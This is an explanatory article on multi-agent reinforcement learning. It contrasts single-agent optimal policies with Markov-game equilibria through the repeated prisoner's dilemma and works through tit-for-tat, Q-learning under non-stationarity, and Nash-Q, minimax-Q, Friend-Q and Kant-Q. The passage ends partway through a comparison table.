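# Cooperation and defection when both players learn: equilibria of Markov games compared with single-agent optimal policies

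## What is the difference between an optimal policy and an equilibrium?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward over time. Most of the theory concerns a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same, where the best way to act has an exact definition and is called the optimal policy. Once a second agent is learning in the same environment, that definition no longer applies, because what is best for each agent depends on what the other does. Game theorists instead use the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The two ideas are easy to confuse because they share much of their mathematics. They differ most clearly in games where both players would gain by cooperating, but each would gain still more by defecting while the other cooperates.

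### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 4, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player's reward is then one of four numbers:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (mutual cooperation) | S = −1 (being exploited) |
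| **Player defects** | T = 4 (temptation) | P = 0 (mutual defection) |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Here, defection earns more than cooperation whatever the partner does: 4 (T) rather than 3 (R) if the partner cooperates, and 0 (P) rather than −1 (S) if the partner defects. Two players who both see this and defect get 0 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

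Players face a different problem when a game is repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the study, pointed out that a long game differs from a single round, and that a game with a fixed number of rounds differs from an open-ended one. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then cannot influence the last, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give this argument in *Multiagent Systems* (2009) but concede that people who play the finite game cooperate a good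 deal, especially early on.

The open-ended game has no last round for the argument to start from. Discounting keeps the total reward finite by giving each later round less weight. Each round of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. We can read γ as impatience or as the chance that the game continues after each round, and the analysis is the same. If γ = 0.9 is the chance of continuing, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

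### One agent: the optimal policy

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and reward for every state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't affect these probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards.

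Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition that the best possible action values satisfy, the Bellman optimality equation, in essentially this form:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\Big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is a possible next state, which follows with probability Pr(s′ | s, a) and brings the reward r(s, a, s′). The last term is the value of the best action a′ available in the next state, discounted by one round. The unknown Q* appears on both sides because the value of acting well now depends on the value of acting well in later rounds.

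The Bellman optimality equation for Q* has exactly one solution in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by treating the equation's right-hand side as an operation that turns a table of guessed values into a new table. Applying the operation to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. At γ = 0.9, fifty applications leave at most about half a percent of the original gap, and with further applications every starting guess converges to the same table. An agent acts optimally by picking an action with the highest Q* in each state. Ties can make several policies optimal, but they all have the same value, and at least one is deterministic (involves no randomness) and optimal from every state.

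Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that must bring samples back to base. It can go straight there down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or being destroyed (−10). The longer route passes two sites, with a reward of −1 for each of the legs to them, and carries some risk of getting stuck. At γ = 0.95 the longer route is worth 4.1 and the slope 0, so the longer route is optimal. At γ = 0.5 the delayed reward is discounted so heavily that the slope is optimal. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem, and fixing it determines which route is optimal.

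An agent that does not know the probabilities can still find Q* from experience. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, and each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it makes one correction:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent just experienced and what its table predicted, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap to close. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value in its table, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random from all its actions. In a finite MDP, the table converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable pace.

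### Two players: the Markov game

An MDP treats any other agents as part of the environment. A Markov game, or stochastic game, instead has several players, each with its own actions and rewards. The next state and every player's reward depend on what all the players do. With only one player, a Markov game reduces to an MDP. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* brought it into machine learning four decades later.

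The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs in every round, and nothing in the environment changes. To let players respond to the past, we can define the state as the last pair of actions. If each player lists its own action first, the four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, and one player's CD is its partner's DC. The current pair of actions always becomes the next state. The first round has no previous actions, so play can start as if both players had just cooperated.

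A policy that looks only at this state is a memory-one strategy. With two possible actions in each of four states, there are sixteen deterministic ones, and Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, go through them all. Five matter most here:

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
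| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, so once it defects, it never cooperates again. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action after a good reward (3 or 4) and switches after a poor one (0 or −1), so it returns to cooperation after both players have defected.

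### From best reply to equilibrium

*Topics in Multiagent Learning* (MIT, 2024) explains that when the partner's policy is known and fixed, averaging the rewards and transitions over the partner's actions gives an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy of that MDP is a best reply, a policy that earns the player the most against that partner.

However, an agent has no MDP to solve until its partner's policy is specified, so its optimal policy is undefined. Shoham and Leyton-Brown say that the notion of an optimal strategy for a given agent "is not meaningful" in a game, because the best strategy depends on the choices of others.

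In the running example, the best policy depends heavily on the partner's policy. Against a partner that always cooperates, permanent defection earns 40 and permanent cooperation earns 30. Against grim trigger, starting from CC, a defection earns 4 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation still earns 30. The best first move differs between the two cases, so no policy is best against both partners. Littman found something similar in a small simulated soccer game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A Q-learning player trained against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written one, and none against an opponent trained to beat it.

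A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best replies to each other. The single-round dilemma has only one, mutual defection. In the repeated game, two players who both use tit-for-tat and start by cooperating are also in a Nash equilibrium if γ is large enough, and 0.9 is.

That definition, though, tests the two policies only along the path of play they produce, so it doesn't check how two cooperating tit-for-tat players would behave after a defection. Suppose one of them defects once by accident. The two would then take turns exploiting each other, and the player who is about to retaliate can expect 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on, worth about 16.3. It would get 30 by cooperating instead, so tit-for-tat is no longer a best reply. Subgame perfection rules out tit-for-tat because it requires the policies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that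 should never occur.

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's policy depends only on the current state and is a best reply to the other player's policy from every state. In the four-state dilemma, checking the four states is enough to cover every history. If the partner's policy depends only on the last round, the player faces a four-state MDP, where no policy with a longer memory can beat the best policy that depends only on the current state. Finding such an equilibrium means solving one Bellman equation per player, each of which contains the other player's solution.

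The choice of state matters. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, the economists who developed Markov perfect equilibrium, base it on "payoff-relevant" states in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I: Observable Actions*. Under a strict reading of that term, the repeated dilemma has only one state, because no past action changes a later payoff, so players could not respond to a defection.

### What an equilibrium does not guarantee

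MIT's lecture notes prove that every finite discounted Markov game has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state, if players may randomise. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees at least one equilibrium but doesn't limit how many there are. Markov games have no equivalent of the shrinking argument that made the solution of an MDP unique.

Equilibria of the same game can give players different payoffs, which is a practical problem in the repeated dilemma. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone, and each earns 0. Two grim-trigger players are also in equilibrium at γ = 0.9, and each earns 30. In an MDP, by contrast, all optimal policies have the same value. The folk theorems of game theory show that the range of equilibrium payoffs can be even wider. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, any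 achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a partner trying to minimize its payoff. That minimum is 0 in the running example.

An equilibrium may also require players to randomize, which a single agent in a Markov decision process doesn't need to do to act optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. A player who follows a deterministic rule will lose to an opponent who works it out.

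Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had relied too heavily on the concept of equilibrium. They say a Nash equilibrium has "no prescriptive force" and at best identifies conditions under which learning can or should stop. They would rather ask which way of learning does best against a given class of partners, which brings back something like optimality by narrowing down who the partner might be. Their objection seems right when the aim is to advise a single player. A player told only that "always defect" and "grim trigger" each form an equilibrium with a copy of themselves still does not know which to use, because that depends on which one its partner is using. The concept is more useful to someone watching two learners from outside. If both settle on fixed policies and either could still gain by changing its own, that learner has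 stopped learning too early.

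## Why does a best reply to a fixed partner fail when both players learn?

When a player's partner never changes its policy, the player faces a single-agent problem, and methods for solving Markov decision processes will find a best reply. When both players learn, each can apply these methods correctly and both can still end up worse off, because each player's new policy changes the problem the other has just solved.

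### Turning the game into a single-agent problem

Suppose player 1 knows that in state s its partner takes action a₂ with probability π₂(a₂ | s). Player 1 can then average over the partner's actions to get an expected reward and a set of transition probabilities for each of its own actions a₁:

$$\bar r(s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,r_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

$$\overline{\Pr}(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,\Pr(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

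Only player 1's choice is left open in these formulas, so together they define the MDP from the previous section. Its optimal policy is a best reply to π₂. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the same reduction for any number of players. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy, so a best reply to a fixed partner always exists.

In the running example, let p be the probability that the partner cooperates in the coming round. Cooperating then earns 4p − 1 on average and defecting earns 4p. Defecting earns 1 more in the current round whatever p is, so the only reason to cooperate is its effect on what the partner does later.

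A partner with a fixed policy can still vary its actions. Tit-for-tat responds to each of player 1's moves, but its rule for responding stays the same, which is enough to reduce player 1's problem to a single-agent one. If the partner remembers more than the last round, the state must include its memory. If player 1 can't observe that memory, it must infer it from the history of play, which makes the problem harder, but player 1 remains the only decision-maker.

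Current training methods use the same technique. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a family of algorithms that build a pool of policies by repeatedly training a best reply to a mixture of those already in the pool. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains that, for each new reply, the algorithm holds the opponents' mixture fixed, treats their behavior as part of the environment and solves the resulting MDP.

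### Best replies to three simple partners

With γ = 0.9, the two unconditional policies earn the following against three of the strategies from the previous section:

| Partner | Always cooperate earns | Always defect earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 40 | Always defect |
| Always defect | −10 | 0 | Always defect |
| Tit-for-tat, about to cooperate | 30 | 4 | Always cooperate |
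| Tit-for-tat, about to defect | 26 | 0 | Always cooperate |

In the first two rows, the partner doesn't react, so nothing player 1 does can change later rounds. Player 1 should therefore take the extra 1 every time.

Tit-for-tat does react, but only to player 1's last action. The four states therefore reduce to two, according to whether tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or about to defect. Call the best achievable values in those two states V(C) and V(D). They must satisfy

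$$V(C)=\max\{\,3+0.9\,V(C),\;\;4+0.9\,V(D)\,\}$$

$$V(D)=\max\{\,-1+0.9\,V(C),\;\;0+0.9\,V(D)\,\}$$

where the first entry in each pair is for cooperating and the second for defecting. Always cooperating gives V(C) = 30 and V(D) = −1 + 27 = 26. To check that this is optimal, put those values into the entries for defecting, which come to 27.4 and 23.4. Both are lower, so always cooperate solves the equations, and an MDP has only one solution.

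The partner's degree of reciprocity, as Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) call it in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explains the whole table. For a partner that reacts only to the player's last action, it is the probability that the partner cooperates after the player cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the player defects. Tit-for-tat has a degree of 1, the maximum. Always cooperate and always defect both have a degree of 0 because neither reacts to the player. Wolfe and Plotkin show that cooperating more raises a player's long-run average payoff only if the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit, which is 1/4 here.

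With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises the chance of receiving 4 in the next round by r, the partner's degree of reciprocity. That increase is worth 0.9 × 4 × r = 3.6r today. Each act of cooperation therefore brings a net gain of 2.6 against tit-for-tat, where r = 1, and a net loss of 1 against either unconditional partner, where r = 0. Over an endless game against tit-for-tat, the discounted gains add up to 26, plus another 4 if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate anyway.

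The best reply to tit-for-tat also depends on how patient the player is. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that in games of this form, the best reply is to always cooperate if γ is above the cost-to-benefit ratio and to always defect if it is below. With other payoffs, alternating between defection and cooperation can be the best reply. For T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.6, Garrido-Merchán calculates that alternating against tit-for-tat is worth about 7.8, while always cooperating is worth 7.5.

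### Taking turns to reply

In the model that Usui and Ueda analyze, both players look for best replies, but they take turns. One learns the best reply to the other's fixed policy, and then they swap roles. Suppose both begin with tit-for-tat and measure their earnings from a round of mutual cooperation.

| Step | Player 1's policy | Player 2's policy | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
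| Start | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Player 1 replies | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Player 2 replies | Always cooperate | Always defect | −10 | 40 |
| Player 1 replies | Always defect | Always defect | 0 | 0 |

The process stops there. Against a partner that always defects, defecting is the best reply in every state and at every discount factor, as *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves. Each change of policy was optimal when the player made it, but together the changes lowered each player's payoff by 30.

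The first change causes cooperation to break down, even though it lowers neither player's payoff by itself. Along an unbroken run of cooperation, always cooperate and tit-for-tat do equally well against tit-for-tat. They differ only after a defection, when always cooperate does better because it ends the cycle of retaliation at once. But player 1's readiness to retaliate was player 2's only reason to cooperate. Player 1's calculation left this out because, in the MDP it solved, player 2 responds to player 1's *actions* but never changes its rule in response to player 1's *policy*.

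If no one ever defected by accident, player 1 needn't have switched to always cooperate, since it was already earning 30. But with any chance of a mistaken or exploratory defection, always cooperate is strictly better against tit-for-tat than player 1's earlier strategy.

We can picture the process as a walk on a graph. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, connect each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies to its best reply. Tit-for-tat leads to always cooperate, always cooperate leads to always defect, and always defect leads back to itself. A strategy that leads back to itself is in equilibrium with a copy of itself. Grim trigger also leads back to itself at γ = 0.9 if neither player makes mistakes, so two players who started there would have stayed at 30 each. Whether best replies lead the players to defect therefore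 depends on where they start.

### When both players improve at once

A single agent can improve its policy by computing the policy's action values and switching, in each state, to the action with the highest value. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is worth at least as much as the old one from every state. Repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in any finite MDP.

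If two players always cooperate, each earns 30. Either can calculate that defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 4 + 27 = 31. Defecting twice first is worth 31.9, and each further round of defection adds a little more, up to a limit of 40. The proof of the theorem uses essentially the same reasoning. If using the new policy for one round is an improvement, so is using it for another, because the environment is still the same.

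If both players follow this reasoning at the same time, both switch to always defect and both earn 0. Each correctly computed its action values for a partner that always cooperates, but that partner switched to defection at the same time. The choice between keeping and switching policies is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ten times those of a single round. Both players earn 30 if they both keep their policies and 0 if they both switch. If only one switches, it earns 40 and the other earns −10.

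Taking smaller steps doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose each player reduces its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.9. A player who did this alone would raise its payoff from 30 to 31, but when both do it, each gets 27. The next small step is just as attractive to each player, and lowers both payoffs by another 3 when both take it.

When players change policy one at a time, the player who changes gains at that moment, but its partner may lose far more, as when player 2's switch to defection took player 1 from 30 to −10. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from always cooperating to always defecting against an unconditional partner gains 1 per round and lowers that partner's payoff by 4, so a series of individual improvements can leave both players worse off than when they began. This couldn't happen if the two players shared a single reward, since any change that helped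 one would help the other equally.

### Learning from a partner that has changed

So far the players have known each other's policies exactly. A Q-learner has to estimate its action values from experience, and its partner's policy may change while it does so.

The proof that Q-learning converges to the right values applies only in an MDP. A learner can keep exploring and lower its learning rate on its own, but it can't stop its partner from changing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) points out that a learning partner makes the environment non-stationary. Here, that means the averaged rewards and transitions change whenever the partner's policy does.

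Suppose a Q-learner in the running example has exact values for playing against tit-for-tat, a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration. After a round of mutual cooperation, its partner switches to always defect.

The learner cooperates, loses 1 and enters state CD. Its table gives 30 for cooperating there and 27.4 for defecting, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated next. So it cooperates again, loses another 1, and lowers its estimate for cooperating from 30 to 29.6. The estimate takes seven such rounds to fall below 27.4, and by then the partner has exploited the learner eight times in a row. The learner then defects and reaches state DD, where the table still holds the old values of 26 for cooperating and 23.4 for defecting, so it immediately goes back to cooperating. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but it would also make the estimates change more in response to a partner's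 random moves.

Old data can even fit a strategy that the partner never followed. If two players cooperate unconditionally for a thousand rounds and then both defect unconditionally for another thousand, neither reciprocates at any point. But if one of them fits a memory-one strategy to the full record of its partner's play, it will find that the partner nearly always cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection. This looks like tit-for-tat, to which the best reply is to cooperate, but the partner is now defecting whatever the learner does.

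Many modern learners face this problem because they train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Garrido-Merchán points out that the stored experience comes from a pair of policies that no longer exists. The learner would have to correct for changes in its partner's policy as well as in its own. One common remedy is to estimate the value of each pair of actions during training, rather than averaging over the partner's actions, but the partner's policy still keeps changing.

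Two learners can settle on a poor outcome even when their interests coincide. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players receive the same reward and each has three actions. They get 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. A mix of the first and second gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While the partner is still choosing at random, the first action gives −3.3 on average, the second −4.7 and the third 1.3, so each learner moves to the third action. Once both are there, neither can gain by changing alone, and they get 4 when they could have had 10. Their estimates were right for a partner choosing at random, but each partner stopped doing so as it learned.

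This problem can persist even after both learners settle down. Waltman and Kaymak show that, under their definition of convergence, two Q-learners without memory can settle on mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium for such players. This is a counterexample to an argument they set out, that learners who settle down should reach an equilibrium because each again faces a stationary environment and should find a best reply. The argument can fail because an exploratory move by one learner can still set off changes in the other, even if both behave in the same way nearly all the time.

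### An early experiment

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), one of the first studies of Q-learning in this game, showed a clear contrast between fixed and learning partners by matching Q-learners first against tit-for-tat and then against each other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), the final report on the project behind the study, describes the set-up in detail.

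The payoffs were T = 0.5, R = 0.3, P = 0.1 and S = 0, and the discount factor was usually 0.95. Some learners kept their action values in a table indexed by the last few moves. Others used a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from much earlier in the game. Each pair played 300,000 rounds, and the researchers scored the last 100. They repeated every pairing 100 times.

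Against tit-for-tat, both kinds of learner found the best reply, though the table learners needed thousands of rounds and the networks tens of thousands. The researchers also varied the discount factor, γ, for a table learner. With these payoffs, theory predicts that the best reply is to defect when γ is below 1/4, to alternate between defection and cooperation when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate when it is above 2/3. In all hundred games at every setting, the learner defected when γ was at most 0.2, alternated from 0.25 to 0.65, and cooperated from 0.7 upwards.

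Two learners playing each other seldom reached clear cooperation, even though the high discount factor should have encouraged it. Pairs of table learners did best, but some settled into unequal cycles, such as alternating between mutual cooperation and one player exploiting the other. Pairs cooperated much less if either player was a network. Having a longer memory than its partner gave a player a slight advantage, but pairs cooperated most when both remembered only one round.

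Sandholm and Crites attributed the difficulty partly to non-stationarity. The clear results against tit-for-tat support them, since the same learners failed only when the partner was learning too. Exploration also mattered a great deal. The standard schedule reduced random play so quickly that it stopped after roughly 6,200 of the 300,000 rounds, leaving little time for either learner to discover how the other had changed. In tests of learners with different memories, a schedule about ten times slower produced significantly more cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer find that learners that never stop exploring keep moving from one pair of strategies to another.

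The same project also succeeded with several learners at once. Four neural-network Q-learners each controlled one elevator in a simulated ten-story building, with no direct access to the others' decisions. In heavy downward traffic, passengers waited 14.9 seconds on average, compared with 15.1 seconds under the best conventional algorithm tested. Each elevator's environment was non-stationary too, because the other three were learning. But all four received the same reward, so none could gain at another's expense.

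## How are Bellman's equations written for two players who optimise at once?

In a Markov game, each player has its own Bellman equation, and each equation contains the policy that solves the other. Let Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) be the value to player 1 when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, and let V₁(s) be the value to player 1 of being in s. For either player i,

$$Q_i(s,a_1,a_2)=r_i(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V_i(s')$$

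and the values of the states satisfy

$$V_1(s)=\max_{a_1}\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

$$V_2(s)=\max_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q_2(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Each player's policy, π₁ or π₂, must also use only actions that reach the maximum in that player's equation.

The equation for Qᵢ is the same as in the single-agent case, except that the reward and the next state depend on both players' actions. In the equation for V₁, player 1 maximizes over its own action but can only average over its partner's, using the probabilities in π₂. Those probabilities have to come from player 2's own maximization, which averages over π₁.

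If π₂ were fixed, player 1's equation would be an ordinary Bellman equation with exactly one solution. When both players optimise, the unknowns are two tables of values and two policies, which must satisfy both players' equations at once. The policies are listed as unknowns because the values don't always determine them. When two of player 1's actions tie, any mixture of them satisfies player 1's equation, but perhaps only one mixture also satisfies player 2's.

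A solution to the coupled equations is a Markov perfect equilibrium. A proposed solution is easy to check by holding each player's policy fixed in turn, solving the other player's MDP, and seeing whether that player could do better. Finding a solution is harder. A single agent can start with a guess of its value function and apply its Bellman equation repeatedly. With two players, the right-hand side also depends on their policies, so any such procedure must include a rule for deriving policies from action values.

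### What can replace the maximum?

Once we have a guess for the value of every state, the numbers Q₁ and Q₂ in each state form a one-round game, called a stage game, whose payoffs include estimated future rewards. A single agent would take the largest number. Researchers have proposed several replacements for this maximum when there are two players, and they lead to very different behavior.

Shapley's 1953 paper dealt with zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. His replacement is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself, whatever its partner does:

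$$V_1(s)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

If each payoff in the stage game changes by at most some amount, the guaranteed payoff also changes by at most that amount, so the shrinking argument for MDPs carries over. An operation that shrinks the gap between any two guesses in this way is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a table that it leaves unchanged. In a zero-sum game, the policies at that fixed point are an equilibrium.

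Garrido-Merchán gives an example that can be solved by hand. Two states alternate whatever the players do, and γ = 0.9. In state 0 the players play matching pennies, where player 1 can guarantee an average of 0. In state 1, player 1 chooses between a row that yields 0 or 3 and a row that yields 2 or −1, depending on player 2's column. Choosing each row with probability 1/2 yields an average of 1 against either column, which is the most player 1 can guarantee. So V(0) = 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), and solving these gives V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26. Littman's minimax-Q estimates such values from experience.

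The minimax operation is still a contraction when the game isn't zero-sum, but its fixed point then gives the payoff a player can guarantee even if its partner tries to minimise that payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this guaranteed payoff is 0, and a player secures it by defecting.

Friend-Q makes the opposite assumption, that the partner will help. It replaces the maximum over a player's own actions with the maximum over all pairs of actions. The resulting operator is also a contraction with one fixed point. If the players share a reward and each state has a single best pair of actions, they will find that pair. In the running example, the pair with the highest value for each player is to defect while its partner cooperates. Both players therefore defect, and each gets 0 instead of the 40 listed in its table.

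### The Nash value of a stage game

Neither minimax nor Friend-Q takes the partner's actual rewards into account. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proposed using the payoff from a Nash equilibrium of the stage game as the value of each state. Each learner must then estimate its partner's action values as well as its own. Any fixed point of this operation solves the coupled equations, since neither player can gain by changing its action in any state. But a stage game may have several equilibria, so the operation isn't fully defined without a rule for choosing among them.

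Suppose that in the running example we guess the values that two grim-trigger players would earn: 30 in state CC and 0 in the other three. Player 1's payoffs in the stage game are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 + 27 = 30 | −1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this stage game. The stage game is the same in all four states, because neither the rewards nor the next state depends on the current one. Grim trigger nevertheless cooperates in CC and defects in the other three, whereas a rule that selects an equilibrium from the stage game alone must select the same one in every state. All four states then have the same value, so the future adds the same amount to every payoff. This leaves the one-round dilemma, whose only equilibrium is mutual defection. Nash-Q with such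 a rule therefore ends in permanent defection, even though grim trigger also solves the coupled equations.

The Nash operation isn't a contraction either. If the guess is still 0 for three of the states but 1.12 for CC, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.008 = 4.008. That is slightly more than the 4 from defecting alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the guess for CC is 1.11, mutual cooperation is worth 3.999, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the rule picks the best equilibrium, a change of 0.01 in the guess therefore changes the result by about 4.

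Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges under restrictions on the stage games that arise during learning. Either every game must have a pair of actions that is best for both players, or every game must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither player would be hurt if the other changed action. Shoham, Powers and Grenager object that these conditions are close to the shared-reward and zero-sum cases that researchers could already handle, and are hard to verify in advance because they apply to every intermediate table. They also point out that players who need an outside authority to select an equilibrium have little reason to use learning for coordination. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, since learning converged consistently in one of Hu and Wellman's two grid games even though the stage games violated them.

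### Kant-Q: the best action if everyone takes it

Each of these rules leads to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, get cooperation by changing the question. Their learner asks which action it would want every player to take. This makes sense only in a symmetric game, where the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. For each state and action, Kant-Q stores the value of everyone taking that action:

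$$Q(s,\bar a)=r(s,\bar a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,\bar a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',\bar a')$$

The bar means that all players choose the same action. The equation is an ordinary Bellman equation for one imaginary agent who chooses for everyone, so its operator is a contraction and has one fixed point. In the running example, cooperating is worth 30 in every state and defecting once is worth 27.

After each round, the learner sees its own reward, the next state and whether everyone chose the same action. It makes a normal Q-learning update if they did and otherwise leaves its table unchanged. The other players therefore affect when it learns but not what it learns, which removes the moving-target problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all players' tables converge to the same values with probability 1, as long as every matched action keeps occurring in every state and the learning rates shrink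 suitably. The resulting policy is what the economist John Roemer calls a simple Kantian equilibrium, in which no player would prefer a different deterministic policy for everyone. If the best common action is unique in each state, the players eventually agree on it.

A Kantian equilibrium need not be an equilibrium in the sense used so far. In the repeated dilemma, the Kantian solution is to always cooperate, but the best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to always defect.

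Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Kant-Q in a repeated dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.9. After 300,000 rounds, the Kant-Q learners always cooperated in all five runs, while independent Q-learners and Friend-Q learners always defected. Q-learners trained on the average of the two rewards also cooperated.

The other test was a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent asks for up to 50 tons of fish, and whatever remains in the lake doubles, up to 20 tons per agent. Taking 10 tons each from a full lake is sustainable. The results for five agents over twelve months were:

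| Learner | Months before collapse (maximum 12) | Catch per agent, tons | Equality of catches (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Q-learning on the average reward, ε = 0.1 | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |

Kant-Q did equally well with 200 agents under shared exploration, where all agents draw their random actions from the same seed and so make identical choices throughout training. Without shared exploration, five agents with eight possible catches seldom chose the same one, and their tables hardly changed.

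That dependence on a common seed limits what we can conclude from the fishery result. During training, the group behaves as a single agent, so no member ever experiences the result of taking more than the others. Kant-Q is a reasonable design for copies of one system under one owner, which is the use its authors suggest, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation from learners who each maximize their own reward.

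Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a defector can exploit Kant-Q, which neither detects nor punishes defection. In the running example, suppose a trained Kant-Q player, with values of 30 for cooperating and 27 for defecting, meets a partner that always defects. When the Kant-Q player cooperates, the actions don't match, so the value of 30 doesn't change. When it tries defecting, the actions match, but the update target is 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, the value already in the table. It therefore keeps cooperating and loses 1 per round indefinitely. They suggest testing whether the partner is also Kantian and playing a best reply if it isn't. Kant-Q cannot currently learn tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat requires the two players to act differently after a one-sided defection.

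The four replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement for the maximum | Contraction? | One fixed point? | Is the fixed point an equilibrium? | Repeated dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax: the most a player can guarantee | Yes | Yes | In zero-sum games; otherwise not always | Defect |
| Friend-Q: the best pair of actions | Yes | Yes | With a shared reward, if ties don't cause a mismatch; otherwise not always | Defect |
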